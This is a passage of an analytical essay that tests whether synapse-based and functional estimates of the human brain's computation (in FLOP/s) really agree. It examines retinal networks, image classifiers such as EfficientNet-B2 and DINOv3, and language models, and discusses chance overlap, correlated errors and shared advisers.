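Newer retinal networks barely change the range. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec, 2025) rebuilt the salamander network. The reported parameter counts are consistent with a first layer that applies eight filters, each 15 pixels square and 40 frames deep, at 36 × 36 positions in the image. That layer takes 93 million multiply-and-add steps, and the later layers bring the total to about 104 million. At two FLOP per step and 100 predictions a second, the network needs 2×10^10 FLOP/s, the same as in 2019, so the estimate for the whole brain stays at 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP/s. The team also tried designs with one-fifth to one-eighth as many parameters, which were better at predicting how strongly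 a cell would fire but worse at predicting when. Even if their computing needs fell as much as their parameter counts, the estimate would drop by less than one order of magnitude.

Other recent work has aimed at accuracy. Azeglio, Calbiague Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina*, changed the first layer of Maheswaranathan's network so that it also multiplies the values of neighbouring pixels together. On the salamander data this raised the correlation from 0.72 to 0.75, close to the ceiling of 0.80. With filters of the same size, the extra multiplications would increase the computation in the first layer, which already accounts for most of the network's total. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review, calls deep networks the most successful models of these responses so far and suggests that two layers may be too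 few for moving natural scenes. But it also attributes the networks' flexibility to their large number of parameters, so, as with Beniaguev's network for a single neuron, a good fit doesn't show that so much computation is needed.

Even a perfectly accurate estimate for the retina might not apply to the rest of the brain. The retina has fewer connections than the cortex, and signals pass through it almost entirely in one direction, so it may take less computation to imitate. Moravec argued that it could instead be denser in computation than average, because vision is important enough to have created strong evolutionary pressure to perfect it. Meister sees nothing particularly simple about the retina, which probably has a hundred cell types and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. He was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to get an upper limit on the computation needed to simulate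 the brain, though he hadn't done the calculation.

### The visual cortex

The visual cortex receives the retina's output through a relay. Its first stage, V1, responds to simple features such as lines and edges, and later stages respond to more complex ones. Carlsmith compares the visual cortex with EfficientNet-B2, a 2019 image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. The right label is among its first five guesses 95 per cent of the time, which is roughly human accuracy. Classifying each picture takes about 10^9 FLOP. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the classifier would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match their speed.

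Some evidence suggests that image classifiers and the visual cortex work in similar ways. Networks trained only to label photographs develop units that detect edges and curves, as neurons in the visual cortex do. In 2019, Santiago Cadena and colleagues used such a network to predict spikes in monkey V1, and it accounted for 51.6 per cent of the variance they considered explainable. A network trained directly on the monkeys' neural data accounted for slightly less, 49.8 per cent.

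To turn 10^10 FLOP/s into a figure for the brain, Carlsmith has to estimate what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes to tasks like image classification and how much more computation the classifier would need to fully match a person. He calls both estimates "very made-up".

| Estimate | Share matched (made up) | As a share of the brain's neurons | Extra computation (made up) | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
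|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of visual cortex | 0.1–1% | 10× | 10^13–10^14 |
| Middle | 1% of visual cortex | 0.01–0.1% | 100× | 10^15–10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003–0.03% | 1,000× | 3×10^16–3×10^17 |

In the middle row, for example, 10^10 FLOP/s times 100 is 10^12 FLOP/s. If that is equivalent to 0.1 per cent of the brain, matching the whole brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, and if it is equivalent to 0.01 per cent, 10^16 FLOP/s.

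The neuron counts behind the third column are also rough. Carlsmith uses a range of 3×10^8 to 3×10^9 neurons for V1, because a 1995 estimate of about 3×10^8 looks low compared with newer counts in chimpanzees. He found no good source for the whole visual cortex, so he uses a ballpark range of 10^9 to 10^10. The upper figure is more than half of all the neurons in the cortex, which he thinks is probably too many.

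The tenfold multiplier in the fourth column roughly reflects the difference between the classifier's 150,000 input values and the million fibres of the optic nerve. The hundredfold one is the extra computation needed by BiT-L, a larger classifier that performs better on photographs unlike those it trained on. Carlsmith writes of the thousandfold one that he "basically just pulled this number out of thin air". He doesn't treat it as an upper limit, since people can tell apart far more than 1,000 kinds of object and can recognise individual objects, such as a particular mug. When he wrote, classifiers could also lose 40 to 45 per cent of their accuracy on a set of less tidy photographs.

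He is more worried about the share, because it may have no right value. He asks, "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" A wheelbarrow and a horse can both move a load, but a wheelbarrow doesn't do a measurable part of what legs do, and the same may be true of an image classifier and the visual cortex. If so, choosing a very small share, such as a millionth, doesn't make the estimate cautious, because no smaller share would be right either.

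Research on V1 makes this objection hard to dismiss. In mice, V1 activity also reflects how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze, and the same neurons can carry signals about both movement and what the animal sees. Meister doubts that assigning a job to each small piece of the brain will succeed, because the pieces are so heavily interconnected. Cadena's recordings suggest one way to estimate how closely the classifier matches V1. In about half of the 307 neurons, the image explained a worthwhile part of the activity, on average 28 per cent. The classifier could predict about half of that part. Multiplying the three gives 7 per cent of V1's activity, well above the 1 per cent in Carlsmith's high estimate. But the classifier can predict some of a neuron's activity without doing that share of its work.

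The estimates also depend on the choice of visual task. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and locates several objects in a picture, used 3×10^11 FLOP per image, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. Using it as the starting point could raise the estimate in every row of the table by two orders of magnitude or more, though the shares and multipliers would also need rethinking.

Zarncke's *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* makes a simpler version of the estimate with a larger classifier, CoAtNet-7, which uses 2.6×10^12 FLOP per image. Zarncke matches it to the whole of V1 and scales by neurons:

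**2.6×10^12 FLOP × 10 images a second × (86 billion ÷ 280 million neurons) = 8×10^15 FLOP/s**

Zarncke's estimate falls within Carlsmith's middle range, but only because two large differences partly cancel out. CoAtNet-7 uses 2,600 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2, but Zarncke counts it as doing all of V1's work. With the 1 per cent of V1 used in Carlsmith's high estimate, the same calculation would give 8×10^17 FLOP/s.

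After collecting most of the data, Zarncke concluded that the match between CoAtNet-7 and the human visual system doesn't hold, and considered not publishing the estimate. CoAtNet-7 processes a still image of about a quarter of a million pixels, while the eye has 120 million rods, the receptors used in dim light. The visual system also pieces together a scene from blurred glimpses, builds something like a three-dimensional model of it and tracks moving objects.

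DINOv3, a more recent vision model that Meta released in 2025, covers more of these abilities. It produces a description of an image that other programs can use to classify the image, outline the objects in it or judge their distance. The largest version has 6.7 billion parameters and divides an image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels. At two FLOP per parameter for each square, an image of 256 × 256 pixels takes about 3.4×10^12 FLOP. Using this figure instead of CoAtNet-7's in Zarncke's formula gives about 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain. An image of 512 × 512 pixels has four times as many squares, which raises the estimate to 4×10^16 FLOP/s. With the share in Carlsmith's middle row and no allowance for extra computation, the smaller image gives 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

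Meta also released much smaller versions of DINOv3. The smallest has 21 million parameters, about 300 times fewer than the full model, and would give only 3×10^13 FLOP/s in Zarncke's formula. It is less accurate, so the estimate depends on how good a model must be to count as a match for V1, which newer systems haven't made easier to decide.

### Hearing, speech, translation and the cerebellum

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the engineer Eric Drexler applied the method to other abilities. Kurzweil published two estimates in 2005. Drexler published his in 2019, using Baidu's Deep Speech 2 from 2015 and Google's translation system from 2016.

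| Source | Task | Cost of the machine | Share of brain matched | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Recognising speech | 10^9 FLOP/s | more than 0.1% | 10^12 FLOP/s |
| Drexler | Translating one sentence a second | 10^11 FLOP/s | 1% | 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Kurzweil | Locating sounds | 10^11 calculations/s | 0.1% | 10^14 calculations/s |
| Kurzweil | Work of a patch of cerebellum | 10^8 calculations/s | 10^4 of 10^11 neurons | 10^15 calculations/s |

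Carlsmith lists the first three but did not check them. The estimate for locating sounds uses software by Lloyd Watts. Edge's *THE INTELLIGENT UNIVERSE* describes Watts's wider model of about 15 brain regions involved in hearing, which performed reasonably well in tests comparing it with human listeners. The model was also used to prepare sound for speech recognition programs. The cerebellum estimate is partly mechanistic because it scales a simulation of 10,000 neurons up to the number of neurons in the brain.

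Drexler concluded from comparisons like these that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s would exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity", according to AI Impacts. His two estimates are well below that figure, but they depend heavily on the share of the brain assumed for each task. If recognising speech used 0.01 per cent of the brain, for instance, his first estimate would be ten times higher. The wheelbarrow objection applies here too, because a person listening to a sentence also follows its meaning and notices who is speaking.

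Modern language models make the share even harder to choose. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, a word or part of a word. At two FLOP per parameter, that is 6.4×10^10 FLOP per token. Translating a 25-token sentence every second means reading 25 tokens and writing about as many, which takes about 3×10^12 FLOP/s. With Drexler's share of 1 per cent, the whole brain would need 3×10^14 FLOP/s, 30 times his estimate.

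But Kimi K2 can also write programs and answer questions on a huge range of subjects, so 1 per cent is probably too small a share. If the model does the work of a tenth of the brain, the estimate falls to 3×10^13 FLOP/s. The estimate also depends on the speed, because a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers needs many more tokens for the same result. Kimi K2 has no single matching brain region, whereas someone could try to find one for Deep Speech 2 because it had only one job.

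## Whether the two ranges overlap by more than chance

Agreement between the two methods could mean that their ranges overlap, that their central estimates are close, or that one method could have contradicted the other but didn't. Ranges this wide overlap easily, and only one of the functional ranges has a central estimate close to the synapse-based one. The third kind of agreement would be the most reassuring, but two estimates of how much compute is sufficient can rarely contradict each other.

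### The figures side by side

The synapse-based range runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, with a midpoint of 10^15 on a log scale. That is also Carlsmith's median guess for the type of brain model he thinks best fits the evidence from neurons and synapses. The table compares this range with the main functional estimates in his report.

| Basis of the functional estimate | Range, FLOP/s | Overlap with 10^13–10^17 | Midpoint | Distance of midpoint from 10^15 |
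|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, Moravec's edge detectors | 10^12–10^15 | 2 orders | 3×10^13 | 1.5 orders below |
| Retina, networks that predict spikes | 10^16–10^20 | 1 order | 10^18 | 3 orders above |
| Visual cortex | 10^13–3×10^17 | 4 orders | 2×10^15 | 0.2 orders above |
| Speech and translation (Drexler) | 10^12–10^13 | 0 (they meet at 10^13) | 3×10^12 | 2.5 orders below |

All four functional ranges overlap the synapse-based one, though Drexler's barely does. Together they run from 10^12 to 10^20, extending past both ends of the synapse-based range. The two retina ranges don't overlap each other, even though both are based on the same tissue. Each overlaps the synapse-based range because that range is wide enough to reach both.

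The central estimates agree much less well than the ranges do. Only the visual cortex estimate has a midpoint within a factor of ten of 10^15. Moravec's preferred figure, 10^14, is exactly a factor of ten below 10^15. The midpoint for the retinal networks is 1,000 times too high, and Drexler's is about 300 times too low.

### How often unrelated ranges would overlap

Suppose that functional estimates contained no information about the brain and fell at random between 10^12, the lowest figure in the table, and 10^22, which is close to a rough limit based on the brain's energy supply.

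In powers of ten, the limits are 12 and 22, and the synapse-based range runs from 13 to 17. The visual cortex range is about 4.5 orders wide. A range of that width fits between the limits if its lower end is anywhere from 12 to 17.5, and it touches the synapse-based range unless its lower end is above 17. The chance of touching is therefore:

**(17 − 12) ÷ (17.5 − 12) = 5 ÷ 5.5 = 91 per cent**

A single figure has a smaller chance of falling inside the range:

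**(17 − 13) ÷ (22 − 12) = 4 ÷ 10 = 40 per cent**

Both calculations assume uniform placement, meaning that every position on the scale is equally likely. Nobody has a good reason to believe this of real estimates, so it is worth seeing how far the results depend on it. Changing the limits makes a large difference:

| Limits | Chance that a range 4.5 orders wide touches | Chance that a single figure falls inside |
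|---|---|---|
| 10^12–10^20 | 100% | 50% |
| 10^12–10^22 | 91% | 40% |
| 10^10–10^25 | 67% | 27% |
| 10^12–10^28 | 43% | 25% |

The limits in the last row are the lowest and highest published figures that AI Impacts found. This range is probably too wide, because some of the highest figures are for simulating the brain's biology in great detail.

The chance of overlap also depends on the assumed distribution. If only the centre of a range has to lie between 10^12 and 10^22, and its ends can fall outside, the chance that the two ranges overlap falls from 91 to 72.5 per cent. But estimators may be drawn towards figures they have already seen. If the likelihood of a figure rises steadily from zero at 10^12 to a peak at 10^15, then falls steadily to zero at 10^22, the chance that a single figure lands inside the synapse-based range rises from 40 to 61 per cent.

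Checking only whether the ranges touch is crude. A fairer test is how often a random range of the same width would overlap by at least as much as the real one. If the random ranges must fall between 10^12 and 10^22, this happens 43 per cent of the time for Moravec's range, 67 per cent for the retinal networks and 56 per cent for Drexler's figures, so none of these overlaps is surprising. For the visual cortex it happens only 9 per cent of the time, because a range 4.5 orders of magnitude wide covers all of 10^13 to 10^17 only if its lower end falls between 10^12.5 and 10^13.

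The visual cortex therefore gives the best case for agreement beyond chance, but there are two reasons to discount it. First, it is the best match out of four. If four unrelated ranges each had a 9 per cent chance of matching this well, at least one would do so 31 per cent of the time. Second, Carlsmith used guesses to set the ends of the range after he had worked out the synapse-based range, and a calculation about random placement can't correct for that.

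### Whether one method could have refuted the other

Strictly speaking, no functional estimate can refute the claim that 10^17 FLOP/s is enough. If a machine needs only 10^13, then 10^17 is also enough. If the only known machine needs 10^20, someone might still build one that needs 10^17. Carlsmith notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is required.

For the same reason, two estimates can agree closely while both are far above the minimum. For example, two people might want to replace a V100 without understanding how it works. One counts transistors and gets 2×10^19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times the chip's real speed. The other writes an inefficient program that does the job of one small block of the chip but uses 200,000 operations for each one the block performs. Scaling this up to the whole chip also gives 2×10^19 FLOP/s. Both are right that this would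 be enough, and their agreement might make them more confident, but it isn't evidence about whether their estimates are 200,000 times too high.

A high functional estimate counts against the synapse-based range only if the machine it is based on needs most of the computation it uses. The retinal networks come closest to a test of that range, and three of the four orders of magnitude in their own range are above 10^17. Carlsmith accepts them as only weak evidence that the brain needs more computation than his range allows, mainly because the networks may use much more than the retina's job requires.

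The objection is reasonable, but it would apply to almost any high figure from an artificial network. Unless someone says in advance how efficient a machine has to be, it is hard to see what functional result would have led people to abandon 10^17.

### Carlsmith's argument that the range isn't much too low

Carlsmith doesn't claim that the two methods confirm each other. He draws a narrower conclusion from EfficientNet-B2, the image classifier behind his visual cortex estimates. To get a figure well above 10^17 for the whole brain, he says, you would have to assume that this classifier uses only about 0.1 per cent of the FLOP/s of a model that covers about 1 per cent of V1. The argument has four premises:

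1. EfficientNet-B2 classifies images about as well as a person does, and would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to do it at a person's speed.
2. When a person recognises something, work of this kind takes up at least 1 per cent of V1's capacity.
3. A machine that fully matched that part of V1's work would need at most 1,000 times as much computation as the classifier, or 10^13 FLOP/s.
4. The rest of the brain needs about as much computation per neuron as V1.

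If the premises hold, the whole brain would need at most 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's high visual cortex estimate. For the true requirement to be 10^19, the classifier would have to fall short of that 1 per cent of V1 by a factor of 30,000 to 300,000. He takes this as weak evidence that his range is not "way too low". The argument provides no evidence against the range being too high.

**Human-level performance.** People know about 5,000 faces on average and, by one generous estimate, can tell apart 30,000 kinds of object, while the classifier has only 1,000 categories. Tiny changes to a picture can make a network mistake a school bus for an ostrich. When Carlsmith wrote, it was unclear how far similar changes can fool people. However, in a 2018 experiment that showed each picture for a fifth of a second, networks were more than 5 per cent more accurate than people on images like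 those the networks had trained on, though people generally did better than the networks once the experimenters altered the images.

The figure of 10^10 FLOP/s may also be too high for a fair comparison. It includes multiplications by zero, which the chipmaker Cerebras suggests make up 50 to 98 per cent of the total on ordinary hardware. Leaving them out, much as the synapse-based method leaves out idle synapses, could cut the classifier's FLOP/s by a factor of 2 to 50, which would strengthen Carlsmith's argument.

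Carlsmith chose 1 per cent as the share of V1 because the share must be large enough to explain why similarities between classifiers and the visual cortex show up in brain scans and recordings. Networks trained to recognise objects predicted about half of the explainable activity in two later visual areas of monkeys, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex. Researchers have also used a network to design images that made V4 neurons fire faster than they naturally would. Dario Amodei thought it conservative to match the classifier to V1 alone, because classifiers plausibly do some of the work of later areas too.

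Predicting the brain's activity is different from doing its work, however. Konrad Kording remarked that a trivial observation about a computer could explain half the variance in its transistors' activity. Kate Storrs, who studies vision, told Carlsmith that naming the main object in an image is a tiny part of what the visual system can do. She thinks its core work includes understanding the world as a three-dimensional space that a person can move through.

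The effort a brain puts into a task can also be a poor guide to the computation the task needs. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes a great many spikes, while a computer does it in one FLOP. Carlsmith answers that evolution didn't shape the brain for long multiplication, and that spotting food and predators is a fairer test of its abilities. This answers the arithmetic example well, but not the wheelbarrow objection. If the share has no right value, the argument fails at this premise.

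**The thousandfold allowance.** The allowance of a thousand was a guess, and CoAtNet-7 already exceeds it, using 2,600 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2. One way to replace the guess is to start from a more capable model. The largest version of DINOv3 would need about 3.4×10^13 FLOP/s to process ten small images a second. If it does at least 1 per cent of V1's work, with no further allowance, the whole brain needs at most 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. The top of the synapse-based range would then be too low by at most a factor of ten. The 1 per cent is still a guess, but it is easier to believe than it was for EfficientNet-B2 because DINOv3 can do much more than sort pictures into categories.

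Scaling from the visual cortex to the whole brain by neuron count probably gives too high a figure, because most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those have few synapses. Carlsmith notes that the visual cortex may make up a larger share of the brain by volume, energy use or synapses than by neurons, which would lower the estimate. However, V1's neurons are unusually tightly packed, so its share by volume may not be much larger. Some other region may do something that takes much more computation per neuron than vision, and evidence from vision can't rule that out.

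### Earlier comparisons

Carlsmith wasn't the first to put the two methods side by side. The computer scientist Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, compared three estimates:

- **Synapses:** 10^15 synapses at about 10 impulses a second give 10^16 operations per second.
- **Retina:** 10^6 nerve fibres, each needing 100 additions 100 times a second, give 10^10 additions per second. Merkle took the brain to be 100 to 10,000 times larger than the retina, which gives 10^12 to 10^14.
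- **Energy:** Sending an impulse one millimetre takes about 5×10^-15 joules. With 10 watts to spend, the brain can send impulses a total of 2×10^15 millimetres each second. Merkle estimated that a signal passes about one synapse per millimetre, so this is also about 2×10^15 synapse operations per second.

The synapse and energy figures are close, but the synapse figure falls outside the retina range and is 100 to 10,000 times higher. Merkle acknowledged a gap of two orders of magnitude between the energy and retina estimates. He suggested that an addition is more powerful than a synapse firing, so it was "perhaps not surprising" that the brain performs fewer additions. He concluded that the brain's raw power is between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

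His explanation may well be right, but it means that he was comparing different units, and that his final range of 10^13 to 10^16 is wide because it had to include answers that disagreed. Anyone who cites that range as a result on which several methods converge is mistaken.

Later data would have narrowed the gap between Merkle's two estimates. At the 0.1 to 1 spikes per second that Carlsmith uses, Merkle's 10^15 synapses would give 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second, and the low end of that range just meets the top of his retina range. The closer agreement comes from a better estimate of how often neurons fire, not from anything about the retina.

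In 1998, Moravec used a different kind of cross-check, comparing his retina-based estimate of the brain's speed with an estimate of its memory. The speed estimate was 100 million MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. If each of 10^14 synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which he wrote "agrees" with the speed estimate. He relied on a rule of thumb that computers have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. But memory and speed are different quantities, and Moravec himself listed exceptions to the rule, such as audio and video processors, which have far more speed for their memory, and automatic data libraries, which have far less.

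According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he began in the early 1970s by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, and got about 10^12 operations per second, which is lower than both of his later estimates from the retina. So counting the brain's basic operations once gave him a lower figure than the functional method, the reverse of what Merkle found.

Ray Kurzweil's two functional estimates from 2005, for locating sounds and for part of the cerebellum, were 10^14 and 10^15 calculations per second. In the epilogue of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he says each human brain is limited to between 10^16 and 10^19. AI Impacts' reconstruction of his forecast, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, gives his total for all living people as about 10^26, or roughly 10^16 each. That working figure is 10 to 100 times higher than his two functional estimates. His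 overall range shares one order of magnitude with the synapse-based range, the same overlap as the retinal networks.

The closest match comes from a short blog post by the computer scientist Adams (2013), *What is the Computational Capacity of the Brain?*. He multiplied 10^9 neurons by 1,000 connections each, 100 spikes a second and 10 FLOP per spike, and got 10^15 FLOP/s. Moravec's retina method gave him 10^14, which he said "isn't impossibly far away". He also warned readers not to take either estimate too seriously.

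The match depends on two large errors that cancel out. His neuron and connection counts imply 10^12 synapses, 100 to 1,000 times fewer than Carlsmith uses, while his firing rate is 100 to 1,000 times higher:

| Inputs | Synapse-based result, FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Adams's own | 10^15 |
| With Carlsmith's synapse count only | 10^17–10^18 |
| With Carlsmith's firing rate only | 10^12–10^13 |
| With both | 10^14–10^16 |

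If a reader in 2013 had corrected only the number of synapses, the two methods' estimates would have differed by three to four orders of magnitude. No one could have detected either error from the original agreement.

### Agreement that depends on the date

Functional estimates depend on the software available when someone makes them. Zarncke's formula gives 3×10^12 FLOP/s for the brain with EfficientNet-B2, from 2019, which is below the synapse-based range. With CoAtNet-7 or the largest DINOv3, the result is well inside that range. Replacing the translation system in Drexler's estimate with Kimi K2 has a similar effect if the assumed share of the brain stays the same.

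Newer software doesn't always raise the figure. Rebuilding the salamander network didn't change the retinal estimate, and engineers also look for ways to do old tasks with less computation. Learn2Compress, a Google tool from 2018, produced an image classifier that was 22 times smaller than a standard one and a few percentage points less accurate. An estimator who looks for the best available machine will usually get a higher figure than one who looks for the least computationally demanding machine that is good enough, though both choices are defensible.

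The number of synapses in a brain doesn't depend on the state of software. Synapse-based estimates change mainly when neuroscientists revise a measurement or decide that a model needs more or less detail. If the functional estimates keep changing while the synapse-based range stays the same, some of them will fall inside a range four orders of magnitude wide for years at a time. A more demanding test would fix the task, the standard of performance and the share of the brain before anyone looked up how much computation the machine uses.

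## How independent the two methods are

Two estimates are independent if knowing the error in one doesn't help predict the error in the other. Suppose we learn that the synapse-based figure for the brain is ten times too high. If the functional figure is then more likely to be too high as well, the errors are correlated, and the second estimate adds less information than the first did.

### Why correlation matters

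Suppose each method has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 30. If someone averages the two figures on a log scale, the typical error of the average is:

**1.5 × √((1 + correlation) ÷ 2)**

Suppose each estimate is typically off by 1.5 orders of magnitude. If their errors are independent, averaging the two estimates on a log scale reduces the typical error to 1.06 orders, a factor of about 11. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, averaging reduces it only to 1.38 orders, a factor of about 24, and the two estimates together are as informative as about 1.2 independent ones. Both the 1.5 and the 0.7 are illustrative, since nobody has measured either.

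Correlated errors also make agreement more common. If the errors follow a bell curve, two estimates of this quality fall within a factor of ten of each other 36 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, and 61 per cent of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.7.

Agreement between the two figures suggests that both errors are small, but it is informative only because we don't know how large the errors typically are. If the errors were bell-shaped and of equal, known typical size, the average would be just as likely to be badly wrong when the figures coincided as when they were three orders of magnitude apart. The two figures could also agree because the same large error affects both.

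### Inputs that cancel

The clearest shared input is the number of synapses in the brain. When an estimator scales up from the retina by synapses, the calculation is:

**FLOP/s = (retina's cost ÷ retina's synapses) × brain's synapses**

The part in brackets is the number of FLOP per synapse per second. The synapse-based method also multiplies this figure by the brain's synapse count, but it gets the figure from the firing rate and the FLOP allowance. The synapse count cancels out when the two results are compared, so the comparison depends only on the two figures for FLOP per synapse per second.

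Moravec estimated the retina's computation at 10^9 calculations per second. The retina has about 10^9 synapses, so his estimate works out to about 1 calculation per synapse per second, which is within the synapse-based range of 0.1 to 100. The two methods would agree equally well if the brain's synapse count were wrong. At 1 FLOP per synapse per second, both give 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain with 10^15 synapses and 10^14 FLOP/s for a brain with 10^14.

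The comparison does test whether imitating the retina takes about as much arithmetic per synapse as the synapse-based method allows. Other retina estimates fit less well than Moravec's:

| Retina estimate | FLOP/s for the retina | FLOP/s per retinal synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge detectors | 10^9 | 1 |
| Sarpeshkar's count of multiplications | 10^10 | 10 |
| One simple model neuron per cell | 10^12 | 1,000 |
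| Maheswaranathan's network | 10^13 | 10,000 |
| Batty's network | 10^14 | 100,000 |

Only the first two rows fall between 0.1 and 100, and Sarpeshkar's estimate isn't really a functional one, because it counts synapses. The third row also uses the synapse-based method's figure for computation per cell.

All five estimates of computation per synapse assume that the retina has 10^9 synapses. Carlsmith takes this figure from Sarpeshkar and isn't sure where Sarpeshkar found it. It implies about ten synapses per retinal neuron, compared with the 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron usually assumed for the brain. If the retina had 10^10 synapses, every estimate in the table would fall by a factor of ten, and Moravec's would be at the very bottom of the synapse-based range.

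Scaling by mass avoids the problem because it doesn't use the brain's synapse count. Moravec took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams, so a 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times heavier. This gives an estimate of 7.5×10^13, which he rounded to 10^14. If the synapse count were ten times too high, the synapse-based estimate would be too, but Moravec's would not change, so comparing the two could reveal the error.

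This independence introduces a new source of error, the weight of the retina. Estimates of that weight differ twentyfold, which is more than the tenfold uncertainty about the brain's synapses. With Sarpeshkar's figure of 0.4 grams, the same calculation gives 4×10^12, which is below the synapse-based range.

The other ways of scaling each share an input with the synapse-based method, but biologists know these inputs fairly well. Synapse counts usually start from the number of neurons, which scaling by neurons also uses. One careful count put that number at 86.1 billion, give or take 8.1 billion. Scaling by energy uses the brain's power consumption, which is also a basis for the firing rate that Carlsmith prefers. Most estimates of it are between 10 and 20 watts.

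By a rough calculation, sharing the synapse count would give the two methods a correlation of about 0.17, if they were equally uncertain and shared no other input. In the synapse-based estimate, the synapse count and the firing rate each span one order of magnitude, and the FLOP allowance spans two. The squares of independent errors add, so the three inputs contribute to the total variance in the ratio 1:1:4, and the synapse count accounts for a sixth of it. With that correlation, averaging the two methods would cut the typical error from 1.5 orders of magnitude to 1.15, nearly as much as if they were independent.

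A correlation near 0.7 would require a shared error in the FLOP allowance, which makes up two-thirds of the total. No formula connects the allowance to the functional estimates, but they could still share an error if the same evidence or the same people shaped both.

### Artificial networks on both sides

An artificial network performs about two FLOP each time it uses a connection. Synapse-based estimates similarly count FLOP for each spike at a synapse, with one FLOP per spike at the low end of the range. If an artificial network has about as many connections as a brain region has synapses, and uses them about as often, the two methods will therefore give similar estimates whatever task the network performs.

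The classifier EfficientNet-B2 can be matched to 1 per cent of V1, which has 3×10^6 to 3×10^7 neurons. Each neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, and each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, so the total is between 3×10^8 and 3×10^11 spikes a second. The classifier's 10^10 FLOP/s is almost exactly the midpoint of that range on a log scale.

The two estimates could have disagreed, because the engineers who built the classifier weren't trying to match a number of spikes and could have found that the task took a thousand times more connections. But the match depends on assuming that the classifier does the work of 1 per cent of V1. If it does the work of 10 per cent of the whole visual cortex, the comparison is with 10^10 to 10^13 spikes a second, and the classifier's computing rate is at the very bottom of that range. Moravec's estimate doesn't depend on this assumption, because he counted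 the instructions in robot vision programs.

Carlsmith also uses artificial networks as evidence for the synapse-based range. These networks perform complex tasks with very simple units, and engineers can often replace one unit's non-linear function with another. He thinks this suggests that the details of how a neuron decides to fire may not matter much. He also uses artificial networks as the machines in his functional estimates. If the success of artificial networks is weak evidence about brains, both arguments become weaker.

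Some individual experiments appear in both methods too. Carlsmith lists 17 results on how well models can predict when neurons fire, and seven of them concern the retina's ganglion cells. Two of those seven are the networks built by Maheswaranathan and Batty, which he later scales up to the whole brain. In the synapse-based method, the networks' accuracy is encouraging evidence that fairly simple models can capture what neurons do. In the functional method, the large amount of computation they need is weak evidence that his range is too low. Both networks were trained on a narrow set of images, so their accuracy and the computation they need might change under more varied conditions.

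### Choices made with an answer in view

Someone who already expects 10^15 FLOP/s may unintentionally choose uncertain inputs that produce that result. The visual cortex estimates are especially open to this because Carlsmith guessed both the share of the brain that the classifier matches and the extra computation it needs. He used three values for each, and all nine combinations give results between 10^13 and 3×10^17 FLOP/s, so none misses the synapse-based range by more than a factor of three.

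Nothing suggests that he tuned the numbers, and he kept the estimates from retinal networks even though most of them lie above his range. But expectations can affect when someone stops looking for problems. A researcher may search for errors after getting 10^20, as happened with the retinal networks, but accept 10^15 without the same scrutiny.

The FLOP allowance has the same weakness, because it is also a judgement and starts from a figure many earlier estimators used.

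### The same advisers

Both methods in Carlsmith's report come partly from Dario Amodei. The project began with arguments he had suggested along the lines of each method, and he also proposed the names "mechanistic" and "functional". For the synapse-based method, he suggested the one-FLOP model of a synapse, the idea that a neuron's inner workings matter only through the signals it sends, and the argument that dendrites add little computation. For the functional method, he suggested comparing image classifiers with the visual cortex, and with V1 in particular as a cautious choice. Carlsmith says that the project grew well beyond these arguments and that its conclusions are his own, not necessarily Amodei's.

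The functional estimates are also linked to one another. Eric Drexler's comparisons between AI systems and parts of the brain inspired some of Amodei's analysis, and Carlsmith also interviewed Drexler. Drexler's comparisons included Deep Speech 2, and Amodei was first author on the paper that introduced it. The approach behind Drexler's figures and the visual cortex estimates was therefore not discovered independently in the two cases.

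Adam Marblestone, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also advised on both methods. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, he was fairly comfortable with a low estimate of 1 FLOP per spike at a synapse and a high one of about 100, the same limits that Carlsmith uses. His best guess was 10 to 100, which gives 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His figures aren't fully independent of Carlsmith's report, because he had read a draft of it and compared his high figure with the estimate by Sarpeshkar that the report also relies on. He also thought there was a substantial chance that his estimates rested on a basic mistake.

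He had stronger doubts about the functional method. The visual cortex might be predicting future inputs and rewards instead of detecting objects, so he considered any estimate based on comparing it with current networks highly uncertain. He did find the retinal networks fairly persuasive evidence that simplified models of the retina are feasible.

Several other interviewees contributed to both sides:

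- **Stephen Baccus** co-wrote the paper on the salamander network and supplied the figures for its cost. He also recalled estimates that about five subunits would be enough to model a neuron's dendrites.
- **Barak Pearlmutter**, who vouched for Moravec's robot vision figures, also thought that the computation for firing decisions would be negligible next to that for synapses, and that learning would about double the total.
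- **Markus Meister**, who was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina, also expected that a program could replace large groups of noisy neurons with far fewer variables.

Carlsmith found some of his experts through professional connections and some through other experts he had interviewed. People who know one another may share assumptions about how simple neurons are. He had the impression that experts tend to favour either simplicity or complexity consistently. If so, a group that leaned towards simplicity would set the FLOP allowance too low and would also be too ready to accept a small program as a match for a brain region. Both methods would then give estimates that are too low.

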